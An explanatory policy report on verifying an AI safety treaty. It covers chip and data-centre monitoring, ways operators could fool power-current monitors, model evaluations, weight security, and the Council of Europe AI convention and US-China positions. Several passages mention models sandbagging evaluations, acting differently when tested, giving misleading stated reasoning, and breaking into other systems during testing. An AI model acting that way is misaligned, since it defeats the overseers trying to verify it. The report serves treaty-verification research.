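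Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it helps rule out policies that would fail. It has also led researchers to look for something physical to control, and most have chosen AI chips. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are hard to make and come from few suppliers. But they give off no radiation, and controlling them helps much less once someone has a copy of a finished model.

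### Chips and data centres

An inspector would compare a country's declared chips with sales records, satellite images and electricity use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before these methods fail. It measures size as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The times in the table come from a separate calculation, which assumes each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its maximum.

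| Hidden site | What outsiders could see | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips (10 MW) | A large cooling plant on an unusually small building | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 chips (1 MW) | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 100 chips (0.1 MW) | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years | 9.5 months |

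Satellites can find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody is trying to hide them. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A limit of 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act, is fairly easy to police today because a site too small to spot would need most of a year to reach it. If better methods let developers build equally capable models with 10²⁴ operations, a site of 1,000 chips could train one in a month.

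A state that wants to cheat would disguise the cooling plant or spread the chips over many buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that active concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that nobody had seriously investigated whether outsiders could detect a data centre on the seabed.

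Records of chip ownership help, but they are incomplete. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to roughly a million. That would still be enough for a hundred hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

New chips are much easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential lithography machines. States could register each chip at the factory and track it to a declared data centre. Starting earlier would leave them fewer untracked chips to find.

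### Large training runs

Inspectors at a declared data centre know where the chips are but must find out what the chips are doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a simple method in November. A sensor clamped around a chip's power supply recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, such as answering prompts, or sat idle. Software learned this pattern and raised an alarm when the current departed from it. The method needs no examples of prohibited training, which helps because detectors trained on such examples can miss disguises that were not in their training data.

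Kimpson then hid 188 short episodes of training among permitted work. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. These are good results for a single chip running a small model, but at the same rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore alarms unless they came from many chips at once, since a large training run uses thousands of chips simultaneously, but the experiment did not test this.

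An operator could also corrupt the recording of normal work. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm level made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. The monitor raised no extra false alarms, so an inspector would have had no sign of the problem. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording closely. Kimpson also did not test the monitor against an operator who studies it and adapts to it.

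Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the cables instead. Their device would compute a short digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The auditor would keep only the fingerprints, which reveal nothing about the data. The auditor could then pick records at random, and the operator would have to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check them against the fingerprints and the declared work. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one.

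The device would make it hard to send the results of secret training out through the cables. It would not stop the training itself, and guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the results out on a drive. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it. They estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

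The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let inspectors limit how fast chips exchange data, because training usually needs much faster links than answering prompts. Such limits are becoming a less reliable way to prevent training, because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers in different continents, over ordinary internet connections (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Those models are far smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with them.

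A developer could also split a run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM, an older language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, could in theory have passed as 58 separate runs of 10²². Cloud companies already keep billing records that could reveal this, but they would have to share them.

Chips could eventually count their own operations and report the total. Ansari estimates, from earlier work, that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips and another four years to get enough of them into use. Even then, a government with a specialized laboratory could tamper with individual chips. Ansari argues that, because nobody can make a chip completely secure, the aim should be to make tampering leave evidence, as IAEA seals do.

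### Model evaluations

Inspectors who test a model see its answers and, if the developer allows it, its inner workings. States already have some practice with such testing. Scholefield and colleagues note that the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and that both companies cooperated.

An uncooperative developer could submit a weaker version of its model, or train the model to do badly on dangerous tasks. The developer could also restore the dangerous ability after the test, because further training usually takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original run. Inspectors would therefore have to verify that the model they tested is the one in use. They could compare a fingerprint of the tested model's weights with one from the model running in the data centre, but they would need a trustworthy way to read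 the weights loaded on the chips.

Some chips have a protected area that could in principle prove which evaluation ran on which model without revealing the model. Ansari rates this as still needing research. The version on Nvidia's H100 did not work across many chips at once, as it would have to for a frontier model. Even perfect proof that a test took place would not make the test reliable, since rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's score.

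### Security of model weights

Theft of a model's weights could undermine most other rules, since the thief would not need to train a model. An inspector could examine who has access to the weights, how the developer stores them, and whether hired hackers can break in. States could start such security audits now. Scholefield and colleagues point out that security audits are better established in other industries than tests of AI models are, and less likely to expose sensitive information.

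An audit cannot rule out that someone has already copied a model's weights elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. A government could give its best model to an ally and still pass every later audit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists securing weights among the measures that states must start early.

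Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is the easiest breach to notice, because the developer does it in public, but it cannot be reversed.

### AI agents built to obey a treaty

States resist inspections partly because they expose secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would therefore limit inspectors to the largest computing clusters, where they would check randomly chosen chips for tampering. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes to reduce the need for inspections by building the rules into the AI itself. A government's AI agents would follow its instructions but refuse any that would breach a particular treaty.

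Before acting, such an agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply, interpret them, and estimate the chance that its plan would breach them. If the chance was above an agreed level, it would refuse. For example, an agent told to break into another country's power grid would find the ban on such attacks and decline. The article suggests that states could trust each other's agents with less intrusive monitoring.

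Current models can handle some of the legal work. In a 2025 experiment, judges at a leading student competition in international law gave anonymously entered AI-written arguments average to superior scores, though they found the legal analysis weak. In another experiment, models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary law but did not use that method to reach their own answers. An inspector who read an agent's stated reasoning could likewise be misled about how the agent reached its decision.

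The other parties would have to verify that each agent contains the agreed treaty text and instructions, and that the government does not replace them after the inspection. They would also have to verify that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, but some models act differently when they recognize a test. Finally, they would have to verify that the government uses these agents for all relevant work, since it could otherwise give a prohibited task to an ordinary agent or to a person.

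Checking all this would require much the same access to chips and models as checking the treaty directly. The proposal also depends on developers being able to make an agent follow rules reliably, which is the unsolved problem behind loss of control. It cannot yet replace inspectors, though it may be useful for narrow duties, such as a ban on certain cyber attacks, once that problem is closer to being solved.

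### Which duties states could check today

The assessments in this table are a judgement based on the evidence above. They assume that a country admits inspectors to its declared sites.

| Duty in a safety protocol | Could others check it now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declare large data centres | Mostly, above about 10 MW | Deliberate concealment |
| Register new AI chips | Yes, if the few manufacturers cooperate | Chips sold before the treaty |
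| Keep certain chips switched off | Yes | Needs constant access |
| Use running chips only for permitted work | Partly | The best tools are prototypes or designs |
| Have no small hidden sites | No | They look like ordinary buildings |
| Let outsiders test models before release | Yes | The developer may release a different model |
| Protect model weights | Security measures yes, secret copies no | Copying leaves nothing missing |
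| Publish no dangerous weights | Yes | Discovery comes too late |
| Build no model that could escape human control | No | No test can establish this |

Only crude checks on compliance with an AI treaty are ready to use. Inspectors can confirm that a building full of chips has no power, but if the power is on, they can't yet be sure what the chips are doing. This is why two assessments that sound opposed can both be right. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls checks on many agreements feasible even at short notice, given enough political will. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

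A complete halt at declared sites would therefore be easier to check than a limit that lets companies go on serving customers, although far fewer governments would accept it. States could also check compliance with a limit of 10²⁶ operations much more confidently than with a limit of 10²⁴, because a hidden site of 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the higher limit but only three days to reach the lower one. The higher limit would, however, allow more powerful models.

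## Whether the leading AI powers would join

Inspectors can visit only countries that have agreed to let them in. The Council of Europe's convention is so far the only set of binding international rules written for AI that governments have been able to join. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States signed it the same day.

### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

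The convention's purpose is to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), most duties take the same form: each party must "adopt or maintain" measures towards a goal such as privacy, equality or accountability. The word "maintain" lets a government comply by keeping laws it already has. A few duties are more specific:

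- People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must get enough information to contest its decisions, and must be able to complain to an authority.
- Governments must identify and reduce the risks of AI systems and, "where appropriate", require tests before first use.
- Each party must assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.
- Each party must have an independent body at home to oversee compliance, and must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining.

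The Conference can make recommendations, but the convention does not provide for international inspections or penalties. A party can leave with three to four months' notice.

These duties apply in full only to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, a government must "address" the risks but may choose how. It can apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), these measures can be voluntary. Norway chose to apply the principles, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, argued that the convention is unclear about what it covers, and that this is more serious because private companies have such a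 large role in AI.

The convention also has three exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

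### What the negotiators gave up

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the talks from interviews and documents. The European Commission and the United States dominated them. The Commission wanted the duties to cover companies unless a state exempted them, while the Americans would accept binding rules only on governments' own use of AI. Congress had passed no general AI law, and the Biden administration could direct federal agencies but had little power over companies. Canada, Japan and Britain sided with the Americans, who mostly won, but the Commission secured a requirement that each state declare how it will deal with companies. The companies soon stopped worrying, and far fewer of their representatives came to the meetings after a draft of July 2023.

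EU governments, rather than the United States, wanted the exemption for national security. They had just insisted on one in the AI Act and would not let the Commission accept a weaker one in the convention. American officials wanted the convention to cover security agencies, partly so that a government such as China's could not join and go on violating rights in the name of security. The exclusion of defence predates both disputes, because the Council of Europe's statute leaves defence out of its work.

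In December 2023, the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft that contained several stronger provisions. Many were still in square brackets because governments had not agreed on them, and the draft does not show who objected to what.

| Subject | Draft of December 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | One option covered public and private activities alike | Full duties only for public authorities and those acting for them |
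| Bans | Set up mechanisms for a moratorium or ban on unacceptable uses | Assess the need for one |
| How to weigh risks | Severity, duration and reversibility | Severity and probability |
| Whistleblowers | Protect them | No provision |

The change in how to weigh risks matters most for loss of control, because the best reason to act early against that threat is that the harm might be irreversible.

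The EU could give way because its AI Act would bind companies in its market whatever the convention required. Many of its members preferred a weaker text with more signatories to a strict one with few. But the United States has not ratified even this text, and Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that it will under President Trump. The negotiators weakened the duties for a country that may never accept them. In a future negotiation, governments could make such a concession conditional on ratification, for instance by letting the milder rule lapse if the state that asked for it has not ratified within three years.

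### Who has joined, and why China has not

In late November 2026 the convention was still three ratifications short of entering into force. The EU ratified on 15 May, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 23 October the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified five days later, according to the Council of Europe's list of treaty changes. The United States, Britain, Japan and Canada have signed but not ratified.

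China could not have signed the convention, because only members of the Council, the EU and other states that took part in the drafting may do so. The Council opened the drafting to non-European states "sharing the values and aims" of the organization, and eleven took part, including the United States, Japan, Israel and Mexico. Once the convention is in force, the Council can invite China to accede, but only if every party agrees. China would probably not want to, since the convention requires parties to protect the separation of powers and the independence of judges from misuse of AI. According to Hoxtell, some in the Biden administration saw the treaty as a tool in the contest with China. States that want China to join a safety treaty would have to leave out provisions on forms of government.

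The convention would do little about weaponization even if every country joined. A military laboratory that used AI to design a pathogen would fall under the defence exemption. A terrorist's use of an open-weight model would fall under the loose duty to address risks from private actors. On loss of control, the main gap is the research exemption, because developers keep the most capable models in their laboratories for months before releasing them.

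Two clauses could still be useful. The research exemption does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights. OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems during training and testing, and a party could argue that a test that might lead to such a break-in puts people's private data at risk and so comes under the convention. The parties must also exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks that arise in research and in the private sector, which is close to a duty to report incidents. They could add a protocol on frontier models later, though the Council's statute would still be an obstacle to one on military AI.

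### American statements

The United States opposes global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has said so in nearly the same words three times in a year. In September 2025 he told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. At the Security Council on 23 September 2026, he rejected any "globalist scheme" and said he saw no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, according to Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026).

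Kratsios accepts international dialogue, as long as it does not lead to global governance, and wants each country to legislate for its own people. National laws work for many uses of AI, such as those in Kenyan banks and hospitals, but Kenya's parliament cannot regulate a test in a Californian laboratory that could release an agent onto the internet. At the same Security Council meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for international cooperation on the risks, so the leading American companies were more open to it than their government.

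Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed with him. Trump responded to the calls for slower development within two days. Speaking in Ireland, he blamed "negative forces" for raising the issue and said, "Whoever wins with AI, wins." He also said that "we can put safeguards in place", according to MundoNow's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026). On 14 September he called those who wanted a slowdown hypocrites and singled out Amodei, the South Korean news site OhmyNews reported. In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, he mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all" but promised that the government would monitor the technology, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

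These statements rule out a slowdown and a global regulator, but they leave room for safeguards the United States chooses itself and for narrow bilateral deals, such as the hotline with Beijing. A UN convention with a licensing agency is not achievable while this policy lasts. The administration might accept the terms of a convention that only required governments to report serious incidents, but its dislike of the UN would still be an obstacle.

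### Chinese statements

Chinese officials speak much more warmly about global rules. In 2023 President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which supports an international institution for AI within the UN. China's premier proposed a world AI cooperation organization in July 2025, and a year later Xi called for both the development and the governance of AI to be a global effort (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). In May 2026 China and the US agreed to hold official talks on AI (CGTN, 2026, *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). In September, Gold (2026) pointed out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's stance contrasted even with Xi's.

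China's response to the calls for slower development was cooler. On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). OhmyNews took this as a rejection of a slowdown, but Guo may have been objecting mainly to Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American security, which was also part of the question he was asked, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. He called for "open and inclusive" development and did not mention its speed.

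None of these statements commits China to a cap on training, to foreign inspectors in its data centres or to limits on open-weight models. Beijing risks very little by supporting global rules while Washington refuses them, and it wins goodwill among developing countries. A better sign of China's intentions would be an offer that others could check, such as registering its large data centres if the United States did the same. In the 2023 initiative, China also opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, so it would probably resist joining a treaty that Western states had written among themselves.

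### What the new Congress can change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Congress was divided before the election and had done little about AI. MundoNow reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, opposed an emergency moratorium, while House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries promised to make AI a priority. The change of control therefore makes new AI laws more likely, but not necessarily a treaty.

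Only the president can submit a treaty to the Senate, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. Approval takes two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote, so a party with 54 seats would need 13 votes from outside it. In 2012 the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities fell five votes short in the Senate, 61 to 38, even though American law already required most of what the treaty did.

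The US Senate can approve an arms treaty with a rival, as it did in 2010 when it voted 71 to 26 for the New START nuclear treaty with Russia. It is much less willing to bind the United States alone. In 1997, before the Kyoto talks, it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would limit rich countries' emissions without new commitments from developing ones. It would probably object to an AI treaty without China for the same reason.

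A US president can join some international agreements without Senate approval, as Barack Obama did with the Paris Agreement. A framework convention with only general duties might also qualify. But a later president can leave just as easily, and Donald Trump has taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement twice.

Congress can do more through domestic law. American negotiators refused duties on companies in the Council of Europe talks partly because the United States had no general AI law. If the new Congress required developers to test their models and report incidents, a future president could accept the same duties in a treaty without adding to what American companies already had to do. But Trump could veto such a bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

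The election therefore improves the odds of American membership after 2029 but barely changes them before then. The most plausible route to earlier membership is a deal that Trump negotiates with Xi. Republican senators would find it easier to support a treaty he negotiated than the same treaty from a Democratic successor.

### Starting with a core group

Supporters of a convention have proposed ways to begin without every country. The simplest is to let the treaty take effect for a small group, like the core group in the CIGI proposal, and admit others later. This approach depends largely on the rule for entry into force. The Council of Europe's convention needs only five ratifications. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests must be ratified by 44 named countries. It has not entered into force because several of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it.

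A treaty's entry into force could also depend on its members' share of computing power instead of the number of countries. The Kyoto Protocol had a similar rule, which required ratification by rich countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States has 75% of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so a treaty with a threshold above 25% could not take effect without the United States. With any threshold above 10%, at least one of the two would have to ratify.

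The convention could address this problem by bringing its duties into force at different times. Incident reports, shared testing methods and security rules for model weights could apply as soon as, say, 20 states had ratified. Limits on training would apply only once both the United States and China had done so. Early members would gain experience with the less demanding duties without holding back their own companies while American and Chinese companies continued without limits.

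Another approach is to give members something that outsiders cannot have. Safety alone is a weak reason to join, because a country outside the treaty also benefits if the members prevent a pandemic. Suppose that a country gives up benefits worth 5 units by complying and gains only 1 unit of safety from its own compliance. It will stay out and still benefit from the others' restraint. If the members also share chips, models or test results only with each other, and these are worth 6 units to the country, it gains 2 units by joining (1 + 6 − 5).

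Another benefit of joining is a say in how the treaty is run. The Council of Europe's convention leaves its Conference of the Parties to adopt its own rules within a year of entry into force, so the first countries to ratify will influence how much scrutiny later members face. Hoxtell thinks this could persuade others to follow if a few important states ratify.

This approach works less well on the two leading powers, because other countries can offer them little that they lack. Each power most wants the other to slow down, and only the other can provide that. A core group can prepare a treaty for that bargain, but the two governments have to agree to it themselves.

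Members can also put pressure on outsiders, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did by limiting trade with them. Putting such pressure on the United States could easily backfire. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax hours before the first payments were due. A group that shut uncertified American AI out of its markets should expect similar retaliation, and many members also depend on American chips and cloud services. The EU and Japan together could perhaps hold out longer than Canada did.

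### Whether a treaty without the main developers would matter

The strongest objection to starting with a small group of countries is that the treaty would not restrain the leading AI powers. Without the United States and China, it would cover about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Its members would accept inspections and costs while the dangerous work went on elsewhere. They might also come to believe, wrongly, they had dealt with the problem.

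Supporters can reply that important states often join late. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, but France and China, both nuclear powers, joined only in 1992. By then the treaty had inspectors, trained staff and two decades of practice. The precedent is limited, though, because the two largest nuclear powers were members from the start.

A small treaty could also bring some immediate benefits. If 40 countries had common rules for frontier laboratories, a company trying to escape a future American law would have fewer places to move to. Members could warn one another within hours about an AI agent spreading through their networks, wherever it came from. They could also screen orders for dangerous genetic material, which would make biological misuse harder even for someone using a model from a non-member country.

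Limits on training need both the United States and China to join, because if one of them stays out, the other members cannot stop that country's companies from losing control of a model in their own laboratories. Duties to report incidents, share tests and protect against attacks depend much less on who joins, because they help the members in any case. Governments that start with a core group should therefore begin with these duties and avoid presenting the result as control over frontier AI.

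### A real say for poorer states

In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention. It found that the G7 countries took part in all seven and that 118 countries, or 61% of the UN's members, took part in none. Most of those 118 countries are in the global South.

Attendance has since improved. Leaders and ministers from some 160 countries took part in the UN's Geneva dialogue in July 2026, according to OhmyNews. That figure is not directly comparable with the 118 countries that had no part in writing or endorsing any of the seven initiatives, because the countries in Geneva could speak but had no text to decide on.

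The Council of Europe's talks show how countries come to be left out. Five Latin American countries took part, but no African countries did. The Council's negotiating committee has since courted governments in both regions. Uruguay signed in 2025, and Ghana, Cameroon and Brazil were among the countries interested in observer status, Hoxtell found. By then the text was final, and parties from outside the Council must also help pay for the Conference of the Parties.

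A core group could repeat this mistake. If ten rich countries write the safety protocol before inviting the others, those countries may refuse on principle, as India did with the cybercrime convention. Poorer states could write their own text, since 118 countries are a majority in the General Assembly, but they could not make the United States or China ratify it.

The ozone regime offers a model for sharing power. Since 1990, if its parties cannot reach consensus on changing the required cuts, the change has needed two thirds of the votes overall and majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The committee that runs its fund has seven members from each group. An AI convention could likewise require separate majorities of the states with frontier developers and those without. If only the United States and China counted as frontier states, a majority of their group would require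 both, so each would have a veto. They might not join without one, but the vetoes would make the council in the CIGI proposal much less able to stop a dangerous project in either country.

A vote is of limited use to a government that cannot judge the proposal. Without its own technical advice, a small delegation voting on whether to raise a computing threshold would have to rely on the countries whose companies wanted the change. A convention could use members' contributions, scaled to income, to pay for advisers and travel. It could also give every party access to the results of safety tests.
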